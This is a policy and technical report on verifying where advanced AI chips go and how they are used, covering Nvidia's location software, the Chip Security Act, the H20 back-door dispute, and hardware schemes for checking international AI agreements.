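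Nvidia's monitoring software was optional at first. Jacobs, in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*, pointed out that it was unlikely to stop smuggling because operators could decline to install it. Nvidia has since made it harder to decline. In November 2026, Tom's Hardware reported that cloud companies in Southeast Asia had to enrol to become official Nvidia partners, which gives them preferred access to its chips. On 30 November, Nvidia announced that it would require the software from all neoclouds (companies that specialise in renting out AI computing) outside the United States.

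TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that the software covers more than 100,000 GPUs and that Nvidia will also inspect customers' sites after delivery. At an assumed $30,000 each, 100,000 GPUs would be worth about $3 billion, not much more than the value of the servers that one Southeast Asian company allegedly bought in the Supermicro case. Nvidia has not disclosed any penalties for customers who don't comply.

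It is also unclear how well the location data would resist tampering by a dishonest operator. Tom's Hardware describes estimates based on network delays and other data from the GPUs, and TecnoAndroid notes that Nvidia hasn't explained how it will check locations during audits. Because the program runs on the customer's server, the operator might be able to change the result before it reaches Nvidia, unless the GPU itself signs the exchange that Nvidia times.

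Even a reliable location doesn't show who is using the chip. A Chinese company can rent GPUs in Malaysia without moving any of them, and the register will still be correct. The US government is dealing with this through separate rules on remote access, which took effect on 19 November 2026.

### Licences that a chip needs to run

A register and a location check can reveal that a chip is missing, but the chip still works for whoever has it. Embedded licensing would make the chip stop or slow down unless it regularly received a new licence.

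In a simple version, the regulator signs a short file that contains a chip's identity, a licence number and an allowance, such as 1,000 hours of use. The chip's firmware checks the signature and the identity, and confirms that it hasn't accepted that licence number before. It then adds the allowance to a counter in protected memory and counts down as the chip works. The regulator issues the next licence only if the owner has passed an inspection or the chip has recently proved its location. A smuggled GPU would stop working when its allowance ran out.

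Each chip needs its own identity so that a licence can name it. Otherwise, a buyer could get one licence and copy it to every smuggled GPU. The firmware must also be genuine, because an owner who could install a modified version would remove the licence check. Petrie's 2024 proposal, cited in the section on device keys for its warnings about firmware flaws, describes this kind of licensing. It would add the mechanism through a firmware update, so existing chips with suitable security features could use it. Petrie accepts that such a design would be open to physical attacks, but argues that these might be hard to repeat on thousands of chips.

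Owners of existing chips would have little reason to install an update that could switch their hardware off. Nvidia could make new drivers require the update, but a smuggler's customer could keep using the old driver and firmware. Licensing would therefore work best on chips that shipped with it.

Representative Bill Foster, a Democrat from Illinois, plans to introduce a bill in 2027 that would require a licence to operate advanced GPUs, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The system would verify the licence before a chip could connect. Many buyers would see this as a kill switch, and the bill Congress was considering in late 2026 is deliberately milder.

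### The Chip Security Act

That bill is the Chip Security Act, H.R. 3447, which Representative Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced in May 2025 with Foster as co-lead. The newest public text is in Huizenga's (2026) *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, dated 28 June 2026, which proposes adding the act to the annual defence bill. The act would make the Commerce Department require a "chip security mechanism" for advanced data-centre chips that companies export or transfer within a foreign country. The mechanism would have to enable "reliable verification" of whether a chip has gone illegally to a destination of concern, such as a country under a US arms embargo.

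The definition is very broad. It covers "a software-, firmware-, or hardware-enabled security mechanism or a physical security mechanism", and the text lists four kinds:

1. Regular audits or inventories at the buyer's approved site.
2. Regular statements that all the chips are accounted for, from a US-headquartered company, its subsidiary or another entity that Commerce considers reliable. Commerce must be satisfied that the US company or subsidiary has kept secure control of the chips, including their repair and disposal.
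3. Location checks in which a chip exchanges signals with a trusted server, using secure software or firmware.
4. Any other method, or combination of methods, that Commerce finds can show "with significant confidence" that a chip has not been diverted.

The text calls the statements in the second option "attestations", but they come from companies and need not involve any signature by a chip.

The Act does not explicitly require authentication. An auditor could satisfy the first option by reading labels, if Commerce allowed it. The third option would be nearly worthless without an authenticated chip, for the reasons above, so a sensible rule would require one. Commerce could also decide that a count of labels is not "reliable verification" and require auditors to read device certificates. These regulations would determine whether the Act brings authentication into export control.

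The deadlines run from the day the Act becomes law. The last column assumes, for illustration, that this is 31 December 2026.

| Deadline | Commerce's task | Latest date |
|---|---|---|
| 210 days | Report to Congress on the mechanisms it plans to propose | July 2027 |
| 270 days | Proposed regulations | September 2027 |
| One year | Final rule and the first requirements | December 2027 |
| Two years | Assessment of possible improvements, repeated in each of the next three years | December 2028 |
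| Two years after an assessment | Improved mechanisms, if Commerce chooses to require them | December 2030, after the first assessment |

Commerce may also keep a record of each exported chip's location and current user, which would be the chip register described above, and may require companies to supply the information. It may also require companies to report chips whose status they can't confirm, including any evidence of tampering or faked signals. This reporting rule was compulsory in the version that a House committee approved in March, which *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes.

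The Act does not direct Commerce to require anything that could hinder a chip's functions, such as a kill switch, or any location check that needs physical changes to the hardware. It would neither mandate nor outlaw embedded licensing, and it leaves Commerce's other powers unchanged. Commerce can waive the Act's requirements if they burden American companies too much and its other powers are not enough to deal with competition from foreign chips.

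The requirements do not apply to chips inside the United States, which matters for cases like Gong's. A straw purchaser who claims to be buying for an American customer could get chips with no active mechanism, and a smuggler who ships them as generic parts would not add one. Nvidia could close this gap by putting the same firmware in every chip it sells, but someone would still have to notice that a GPU supposedly in the United States had stopped responding.

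By early December 2026, the Act was close to becoming law. Maggie Eastland of Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the last of the congressional leaders whose approval it needed had agreed to include it in the defence bill. Her sources said it had changed very little. The final text was not yet public, and Congress still had to pass the defence bill, which it has done every year for half a century.

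### The dispute over feasibility

Supporters argue that existing enforcement depends too much on paperwork and on companies' own checks. In a statement after the March vote, quoted by Asianet Newsable, the chairman of the House committee on China, John Moolenaar, cited the Supermicro charges as a reason to pass the bill. An earlier report by the committee had concluded that the Chinese company DeepSeek used restricted Nvidia chips to develop its AI model. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group, says that the bill would make export controls more effective. Its sister organisation, FDD, titled its policy brief on the Supermicro case *Exposure of Major Chinese-Linked Chip Smuggling Operations Shows Limits of Industry Self-Policing* (2026). The case does support this criticism of existing enforcement if the indictment's count of 2,107 servers is correct.

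The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents American chip companies including Nvidia, opposed the bill in March 2026. It called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible", according to Newsroom America's account of a report by *MIT Technology Review*.

Foster told *MIT Technology Review* in November that Nvidia's representatives had taken a different view in private. He said they never put anything in writing, but their reaction in technical discussions was "yeah, of course we can do this." Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's request to confirm this. Foster is a co-sponsor of the bill, so his recollection of an informal conversation is not strong evidence by itself, but Nvidia's decision a few weeks later to require Fleet Intelligence from foreign neoclouds fits his account. Eastland reports that after Huang's Senate hearing, the company described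 the software as a "new piece of technology" that can track processors for government audits.

It is therefore hard to call the Act's basic demands "infeasible", since companies have carried out audits for decades and Nvidia has made location software part of its own compliance programme. A fairer objection is that the demands are "untested". A system that works for a cooperative data centre may fail against an operator who has physical access to the chips and a large profit at stake, and no company has published a test of a location system against such an operator.

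Rehman, who disclaims any legal expertise, thinks the Act is too weak. It provides for "periodic" audits but does not require them to be random or at short notice, so a smuggler may have time to prepare. The hair-dryer allegation fits this concern, since Sun and the others allegedly moved the stickers the day before the Commerce officer arrived. Rehman also objects to the one-year deadline for the first requirements, up from 180 days in the original bill, and thinks the record of chips should be compulsory.

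### Costs, older chips and staff

The official cost estimate is small. In *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026), the Congressional Budget Office estimates that the March version of the bill would require ten more employees at the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that enforces export controls. Paying them would cost $12 million between 2026 and 2031. The office also expects the cost to companies to be below $214 million, the legal threshold for an expensive mandate on the private sector.

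That second figure covers only companies that need no export licence but would have to give the government information. The office doesn't count security mechanisms required for a licence, because the law does not treat licence conditions as mandates. Its estimate therefore leaves out what Nvidia would spend developing a secure location system and what customers would spend running it. Those costs could still be modest for each chip, since the Act does not require new hardware, but the estimate is not evidence of that.

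Chips already abroad are a bigger problem. The new requirements would apply when someone exports, re-exports or transfers a chip, so an H100 that has been in Malaysia since 2024 would not need a mechanism until it changed hands or crossed a border. A smuggler would not report either event. Owners could install location software on existing chips, and Nvidia can press its partners to do so, but chips that already reached China will stay outside the system. If the maker and exporters still have their sales records, a register could at least list older chips' identities, so investigators could trace any that turned up.

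BIS would also need people to act on what the system found. Suppose a million registered chips were abroad and one in a thousand failed to report each month for a harmless reason such as a network fault. BIS or the exporters would have to investigate those 1,000 cases a month in addition to any real smuggling. Avellar describes the bureau as short of money and dependent on outdated technology. The administration has requested $450 million for it for fiscal 2027, which Avellar thinks would not be enough.

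Avellar proposes giving much of the work to exporters and independent auditors, and using cheap checks to decide where to send people. Delay measurements would come first. An unusual result would lead to an in-person inspection or a video call in which an auditor tells the operator where to point the camera. Video is less reliable because the operator can stage the scene or generate it with AI. Authentication would make each step more useful at little extra cost. During the call, for example, the auditor could choose a server at random, send its GPUs a challenge and compare their certificates with the register.

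## Authentication when the parties distrust the maker or each other

An American export official who checks an H100 can usually rely on Nvidia to say which device certificates are real, because Nvidia is subject to American law and the official suspects the buyer, not the maker. In an agreement between rival states, one side may believe that the other controls the maker. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, consider how the United States and China could check each other's compliance with such an agreement. They assume that any cheater would be a well-resourced state that could pressure chip makers, run its own laboratories and spend years on an attack.

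Suppose two countries agree to limit the number of accelerators each may own and to declare the chips at every site. Each country then has to prove its own compliance and check the other's. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues expect countries to have both roles in some agreements.

### What each side would doubt

The doubts depend on who made the chips and who has them.

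| Declared chips | What American inspectors might doubt | What Chinese inspectors might doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia chips in China | Whether the operator has moved or altered them | Whether they contain functions that serve the United States |
| Nvidia chips in the United States | Nothing, as these are their own side's chips | Whether Nvidia has left chips off the register or certified fakes |
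| Huawei chips in China | Whether Huawei has left chips off the register or certified fakes | Nothing, as these are their own side's chips |

Device certificates are reliable only if the maker is honest. If Nvidia supplied 110,000 accelerators to American data centres but registered only 100,000, every registered chip would pass attestation and Chinese inspectors would still have the wrong total. They would need a count that did not come from Nvidia. Scher and Thiergart suggest first locating the chips, either by watching the factories or by inspecting the sites each country declares, and then monitoring them with cameras or on-chip mechanisms.

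The inspectors also have to trust their instruments. This is easy with attestation because each side can copy the signed report and check the signature on its own computer. It is much harder with power measurements or X-ray images, since the instrument's reading is the only evidence. An instrument from the host could hide a discrepancy, while one from the inspectors could record the host's secrets. If each side brings its own instrument and the readings disagree, they at least know something is wrong.

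Hidden functions are the hardest problem because a chip that passes a million tests may still have one that is triggered by an input nobody tried. Harack and colleagues list the "asymmetric burden of proof for verifying negative claims" among the main difficulties of AI verification. Testers can prove that a chip leaks keys by observing one leak, but they can't prove that it never leaks them, however many tests they run.

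Closer inspection would help, but it conflicts with secrecy. Harack and colleagues call this the transparency-security tradeoff, in which a state believes that the openness it needs to prove its compliance will make it less secure. They assume that armies and intelligence agencies will run secret work on AI chips and that a treaty may have to cover those chips too. The maker also has secrets to protect, because an inspector who receives the full layout of an accelerator to look for back doors also learns how to build a competing product.

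### The H20 dispute

A public dispute over Nvidia's H20 chip showed how little a maker can do to satisfy a government that suspects it. Nvidia designed the H20, a less powerful relative of the H100, for sale in China under American export controls. On 31 July 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned the company over alleged back doors in the chip. The regulator asked for explanations and "relevant proof materials", according to Xinhua's *China's cyberspace watchdog summons Nvidia over H20 chip security risks* (2025).

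The regulator itself offered little evidence and didn't identify a particular flaw in the H20. According to the translation in Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025), it cited American lawmakers who wanted tracking features in exported chips, and unnamed American AI experts who had supposedly revealed that Nvidia's technology for tracking and remote shutdown was mature. Even if Nvidia could build such features, that wouldn't show it had put them in the H20.

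The timing made the suspicion easier to understand. Ten days earlier, China's Ministry of State Security had warned that some foreign chips might contain deliberate back doors. The White House then published an AI plan that, as Geopolitechs notes, recommended using "new and existing location verification features" to keep advanced chips out of countries of concern. A Chinese reader could take "existing" to mean that the features were already in the chips.

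Fortune (2025) reported that Nvidia denied its chips had back doors that would let anyone control them remotely. In *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, Nvidia argued that no chip should have back doors, because hackers would eventually find and use them. It cited the Clipper chip, which the US government introduced in 1993 to encrypt communications while keeping a way to decrypt them. Researchers found serious flaws in the chip, and users lost confidence in it.

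This is a good argument against putting back doors in chips, but it isn't evidence about what the H20 contains. Attestation couldn't have settled the question either, because Nvidia supplies the device keys, the firmware and the reference values. To settle it, Nvidia would have had to give the regulator the chip's layout and the firmware's source code, and then show that the chips on sale matched them. China has its own accelerator industry, so Nvidia had a commercial reason not to do this even if it had nothing to hide.

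The regulator's concern about tracking had some technical basis, since response times can reveal roughly where a chip is. An operator can prevent this by keeping the chip off outside networks, but that would not stop every hidden shutdown. For example, a counter could disable the chip after 20,000 hours of use, or the shutdown command could arrive inside an ordinary driver update.

A legal penalty would have cost Nvidia little. Geopolitechs puts the maximum fine for a company at 500,000 yuan, or roughly $70,000. Losing the Chinese market was the greater threat. In 2023, the same regulator reviewed products from the American memory maker Micron and failed them within two months, and some operators of critical infrastructure had to remove them. Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025) cites unnamed sources who said that by 12 August 2025,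 Chinese authorities had sent notices discouraging the use of H20s, most strongly for government and national security work.

The regulator does not appear to have published any finding that the H20 contains a back door. China has nevertheless treated a more powerful chip, the H200, with similar caution. President Trump allowed its sale to China in December 2025, but in January 2026 Chinese authorities restricted purchases to "necessary" cases such as university research. BGR's *China Is Cracking Down On Nvidia Graphics Cards (For Good Reasons)* (2026) lists several possible motives, including security, support for domestic chip makers and leverage in trade talks. In November, Nvidia was still selling only small numbers of H200s to China, and Beijing was slow to approve purchases, according to The Business Times' *Empty offices, ties to blacklisted firms* (2026). Outsiders cannot tell how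 much of this caution comes from concern about back doors. If the main aim is to help Huawei, even perfect proof from Nvidia that its chips have no back doors would have changed little.

The H200's route to China gives a suspicious buyer another reason to worry. The Business Times explains that the chips must travel from Taiwan through the United States so that the US government can collect a 25% tariff. This detour also gives American agencies an opportunity to access the finished chips before they arrive in China.

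In July 2026, Beijing denounced a plan to add three export-control measures aimed at China, including the Chip Security Act, to the US defence bill. It called the measures a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

On 30 November, Nvidia announced that it would require foreign neoclouds to use Fleet Intelligence. In *防走私！輝達加強AI晶片出口管控 靠這一招追蹤海外GPU流向*, the Taiwanese news site UDN stresses that the tool is software, not a locator or remote switch built into the chip.

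This fits the distinction Nvidia drew in 2025 between hidden hardware controls and software that customers knowingly install. But that statement defended "optional software features, controlled by the user", and Fleet Intelligence is no longer optional for these companies. A government that suspected Nvidia in 2025 could reasonably see the change as a sign that the company yields to American pressure.

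### Secret features and back doors

Suppose Nvidia had built an undocumented circuit into the H20 that stays inactive until it receives one rare sequence of inputs, then gives a special answer. Nvidia could use the circuit to recognise its own chips, but it would look the same as a hardware Trojan with a trigger to a Chinese laboratory that found it.

Nvidia could explain the circuit and show that it does nothing else. But once the explanation was public, a copier could include the same circuit in a clone. The feature authenticates chips only while it is secret, which leaves the buyer no way to know that it is harmless.

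Hidden timing creates a further problem for an inspector, because an ordinary simulation of the netlist would behave differently from the real circuit. The two-wave paths that look false would also be a good place to hide a Trojan. The maker would have to reveal every two-wave path for the inspector to check the chip properly.

A secret key avoids this conflict because the design around it can be public. In 1883, the Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should remain secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. By the same principle, inspectors from both countries can study the accelerator circuits that store the key and sign with it, and the firmware that controls when the chip signs. Without learning the key's value, they can confirm that it cannot leave the chip.

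Even if the chip's design is public, a dishonest maker could rig the random number generator to produce keys that look random but that the maker can predict. Testing the keys of a thousand chips would reveal nothing unusual. The inspectors have to examine the generator itself or let someone other than the maker contribute to the key.

#### The case for keeping something secret

Supporters of secret features can cite banknotes as a precedent. Anyone can check the watermark, shops have machines that read other features, and central banks keep some features secret so they can detect a forgery that copies everything in the public description. A chip maker could likewise include several hidden features and use one only when a serious dispute arose, so a copier could never be sure of having found them all.

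Secrecy could also add to the protection that keys provide. If a copier has a 10% chance of extracting a device key and a 30% chance of finding the hidden feature, the chance of doing both is 3% if the two are independent. A maker also can't replace the circuits in a chip it has already sold, so it has some reason not to publish a description that would help attackers find flaws in those circuits.

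A secret test works for a central bank because the bank checks its own notes. In a treaty, Chinese inspectors would have to accept Nvidia's word that a secret test had passed, and they want a test because they don't trust Nvidia. The 3% figure also doesn't hold if the attacker is a state, because it treats the chance of getting the maker's keys and the chance of learning the hidden feature as independent. A government that can compel the maker to hand over its keys can also compel it to reveal the feature.

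Harmless secret features also make harmful ones harder to recognize. The undocumented locations that Gu and colleagues found on the H100 are probably normal for such a complex chip. But if every legitimate chip has many features that nobody will explain, an inspector can't treat one more as a sign of cheating. An agreement could instead require an explanation for every circuit in the chip's most important parts and count any unexplained circuit there as a violation.

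Inspectors can keep some information secret without harming either side, such as which chips they will choose or which challenge they will send. Keeping it secret until they use it prevents the host from preparing for the test, and the inspectors can reveal everything afterward. Harack and colleagues list "transparent infrastructure; secret test content" among their best practices.

### Inspecting chips chosen at random

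If neither side trusts the other's documents, they can examine the chips together. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, discussed earlier for its ideas on watching production, proposes that overseers choose finished chips at random and test them. Both sides have to believe that the draw is fair. They can achieve this without a trusted third party:

1. The chips in a batch have numbers from 0 to 9,999. Each country secretly picks a number in that range and adds a long random string to it.
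2. Each publishes a hash of the result. The random string prevents the other side from finding the number by trying all 10,000 possibilities.
3. Both reveal their numbers and strings, and each checks the other's hash.
4. They add the numbers and keep the last four digits. If the United States picked 7,312 and China picked 5,904, the sum is 13,216 and they inspect chip 3,216.

Neither country can control the result, because each must commit to its number before seeing the other's. The country that reveals last could refuse to reveal its number if it disliked the outcome, so the agreement has to treat a refusal as a failed inspection.

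Both teams then image the chip, ideally in the same laboratory and each using its own microscope, so that neither can falsely report a Trojan or overlook one. This method also works on chips already in use, if the operator is willing to lose some.

Scher and Thiergart write that inspectors could start visiting data centres, counting chips and installing cameras immediately. They emphasise that physical access can often replace technology that isn't ready. But researchers have tested image comparison, another part of this procedure, only on much smaller and older chips than an H100.

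The weakest assumption is that the inspectors have a trustworthy layout to compare the chip with. Nvidia would have to disclose the layout, and the comparison would miss a back door that was already in the approved design. If Nvidia showed the layout only to a small neutral group, both governments would have to agree on people whom neither could bribe or threaten.

### Open security modules

A maker can limit what it has to disclose by putting the security functions in a separate block and publishing only that block. Caliptra already works this way. Engineers in any country can compile its published firmware and compare the hash with the measurement the chip signs.

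The four companies that developed Caliptra are all American, and they built it for data-centre owners, not for treaties. Two governments could go further by designing a module together or by having their own experts review every line of an existing one.

They could also share control of the device key by extending Caliptra's use of a random value from the owner. In a jointly designed module, each government could load a random value of its own, and the chip would calculate

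device key = f(fused secret, American value, Chinese value)

where f, as before, is practically impossible to reverse. Even if the United States got the fused secret from the maker, it couldn't calculate the key without the Chinese value. China couldn't calculate it without the American one. The scheme fails only if the two rivals pool their secrets or one of them steals the other's. Each value would have to reach the chip by a route that the other side couldn't monitor, which would probably mean loading it in person.

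The module's published design gives no assurance about the rest of the accelerator. If the unpublished circuits around the module can read its memory or disturb its power supply, they may be able to extract the key or change what the module signs. The design's weakest assumption is that the module is isolated from these circuits. To check this, inspectors would have to study the module's connections to the rest of the chip and confirm that the foundry built the module as published, which again depends on imaging.

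### Verification outside the accelerator

Inspectors may find it easier to put the trusted circuits in a separate device. Harack and colleagues propose installing narrow-purpose verification hardware in data centres. They also propose building a "mutually verified data center", which both sides have checked and which can process secret data without exposing it.

Such a device could be far simpler than an accelerator and could use an older manufacturing process. Both would make it easier to check by imaging, if its designer avoided lookalike cells. Each government could supply several devices and let the other side choose one to install and take the rest apart.

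#### Accounting for the chips' work

Scher and Thiergart describe a method they call compute accounting, in which the operator keeps a record of everything its chips do. Inspectors choose parts of the recorded work at random and run them again in a trusted data centre. If the results match, the record is probably accurate. Cankaya's results suggest that this comparison could be exact if the card models, software and settings are the same.

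The inspectors then work out what the remaining time could have achieved. Suppose a site has 1,000 H100s, which amounts to 720,000 chip-hours in 30 days, and the verified records cover 700,000 of them. If each chip performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second in practice, the unexplained 20,000 hours allow about

20,000 × 3,600 × 4 × 10¹⁴ ≈ 2.9 × 10²² operations

Under a treaty that banned training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations, this site alone could supply about 3% of the operations needed to reach the limit, but 35 such sites could reach it together. Harack and colleagues deliberately assume that training across many sites will work almost as well as training at one, so inspectors would have to add up the unexplained hours across a whole country.

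This method depends less on the maker's certificates because it checks the work itself. It still has to cover every chip, and an accelerator in an undeclared building would not appear in any record.

#### Limiting the connections

A simpler device would limit how much data can pass between groups of chips. In an example from Scher and Thiergart, 128 chips have fast connections to each other but only a slow connection to everything else. They can answer users' questions, since sending text takes little bandwidth, but can't easily join a larger training run.

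For example, if the group produces 100,000 tokens (short pieces of text) a second, at 4 bytes each, it sends 0.4 megabytes a second, well within a limit of 10 megabytes a second. During training, the chips have to exchange updates to the model. For a model with 100 billion parameters, at 2 bytes each, one full update is 200 gigabytes. Sending it at the same limit would take about five and a half hours, while ordinary training may need a new update every few seconds.

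Scher and Thiergart think this bandwidth limit would probably need only minor changes to existing technology and no access to the operator's code. Better compression would weaken the limit. If engineers made each update 100 times smaller, sending one would take just over three minutes, and chips that exchanged updates less often might still be able to train a large model together.

#### Protection against the chip itself

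External devices can help the buyer too. A Chinese operator worried about hidden functions in Nvidia chips could place a Chinese-made gateway between the chips and outside networks. The gateway could block location requests and unexpected commands, however the chips were designed to respond. It couldn't stop a shutdown timer built into a chip, and it might miss secrets hidden in normal-looking output.

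All of these devices work only if no traffic bypasses them. One undeclared cable or radio could carry the traffic that a device was supposed to record. Inspectors would need physical access to look for such connections, and they would need cameras to make sure that nobody added one later.

The trusted data centre is an even bigger obstacle, because both sides have to believe it won't leak their secrets. Scher and Thiergart call it "a tall order". Harack and colleagues conclude that rules about what data centres compute can't be verified today, but could be after about five years of serious effort.

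### Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees

A flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG, is a proposal to enforce the inspector's rules with hardware placed next to the accelerator. Scher and Thiergart credit it to a 2024 paper by Petrie and colleagues. A secure processor beside each AI chip can save snapshots of the chip's memory or control which other chips it communicates with. An enclosure protects both from tampering and may destroy the chip if someone tries to open it.

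To check a declared training run, for example, the processor could take snapshots at unpredictable times and compare them with what the declared program should have in memory. It would send the inspectors only the result, signed with its key, so they would not see the operator's data. It could also refuse to let a chip join a group larger than the treaty allowed. The guarantees are "flexible" because the parties can change the rules by updating the processor's firmware.

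In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart estimated that one version could probably be designed and tested in less than two years and then added to existing chips. No accelerator maker appears to have put one on sale since then.

The weakest assumption is that the enclosure can withstand a government that has the device for years and can practise on many copies. Scher and Thiergart doubt that the security features of existing AI chips are strong enough against states. A more sensitive enclosure would be harder to defeat but would be triggered by mistake more often. If 100,000 accelerators had such enclosures and one in a thousand was triggered by mistake each year, the owners would lose 100 chips a year, worth about $3 million at $30,000 each.

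A FlexHEG also has much in common with what both sides of the H20 dispute condemned, because it can stop a chip from working with other chips and its enclosure might destroy the chip. Unlike a hidden kill switch, it would be public, and each government could study the design and take samples apart. This answers the objection to secrecy but not Nvidia's complaint about controls "beyond user control", because a device that the owner could switch off would be useless to the inspectors.

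The agreement would also have to settle who may update the firmware. A government that could do so alone would control the other country's accelerators. The processor could accept only updates that both governments had signed, but then either could block a change, and a newly discovered security flaw might go unfixed if relations broke down.
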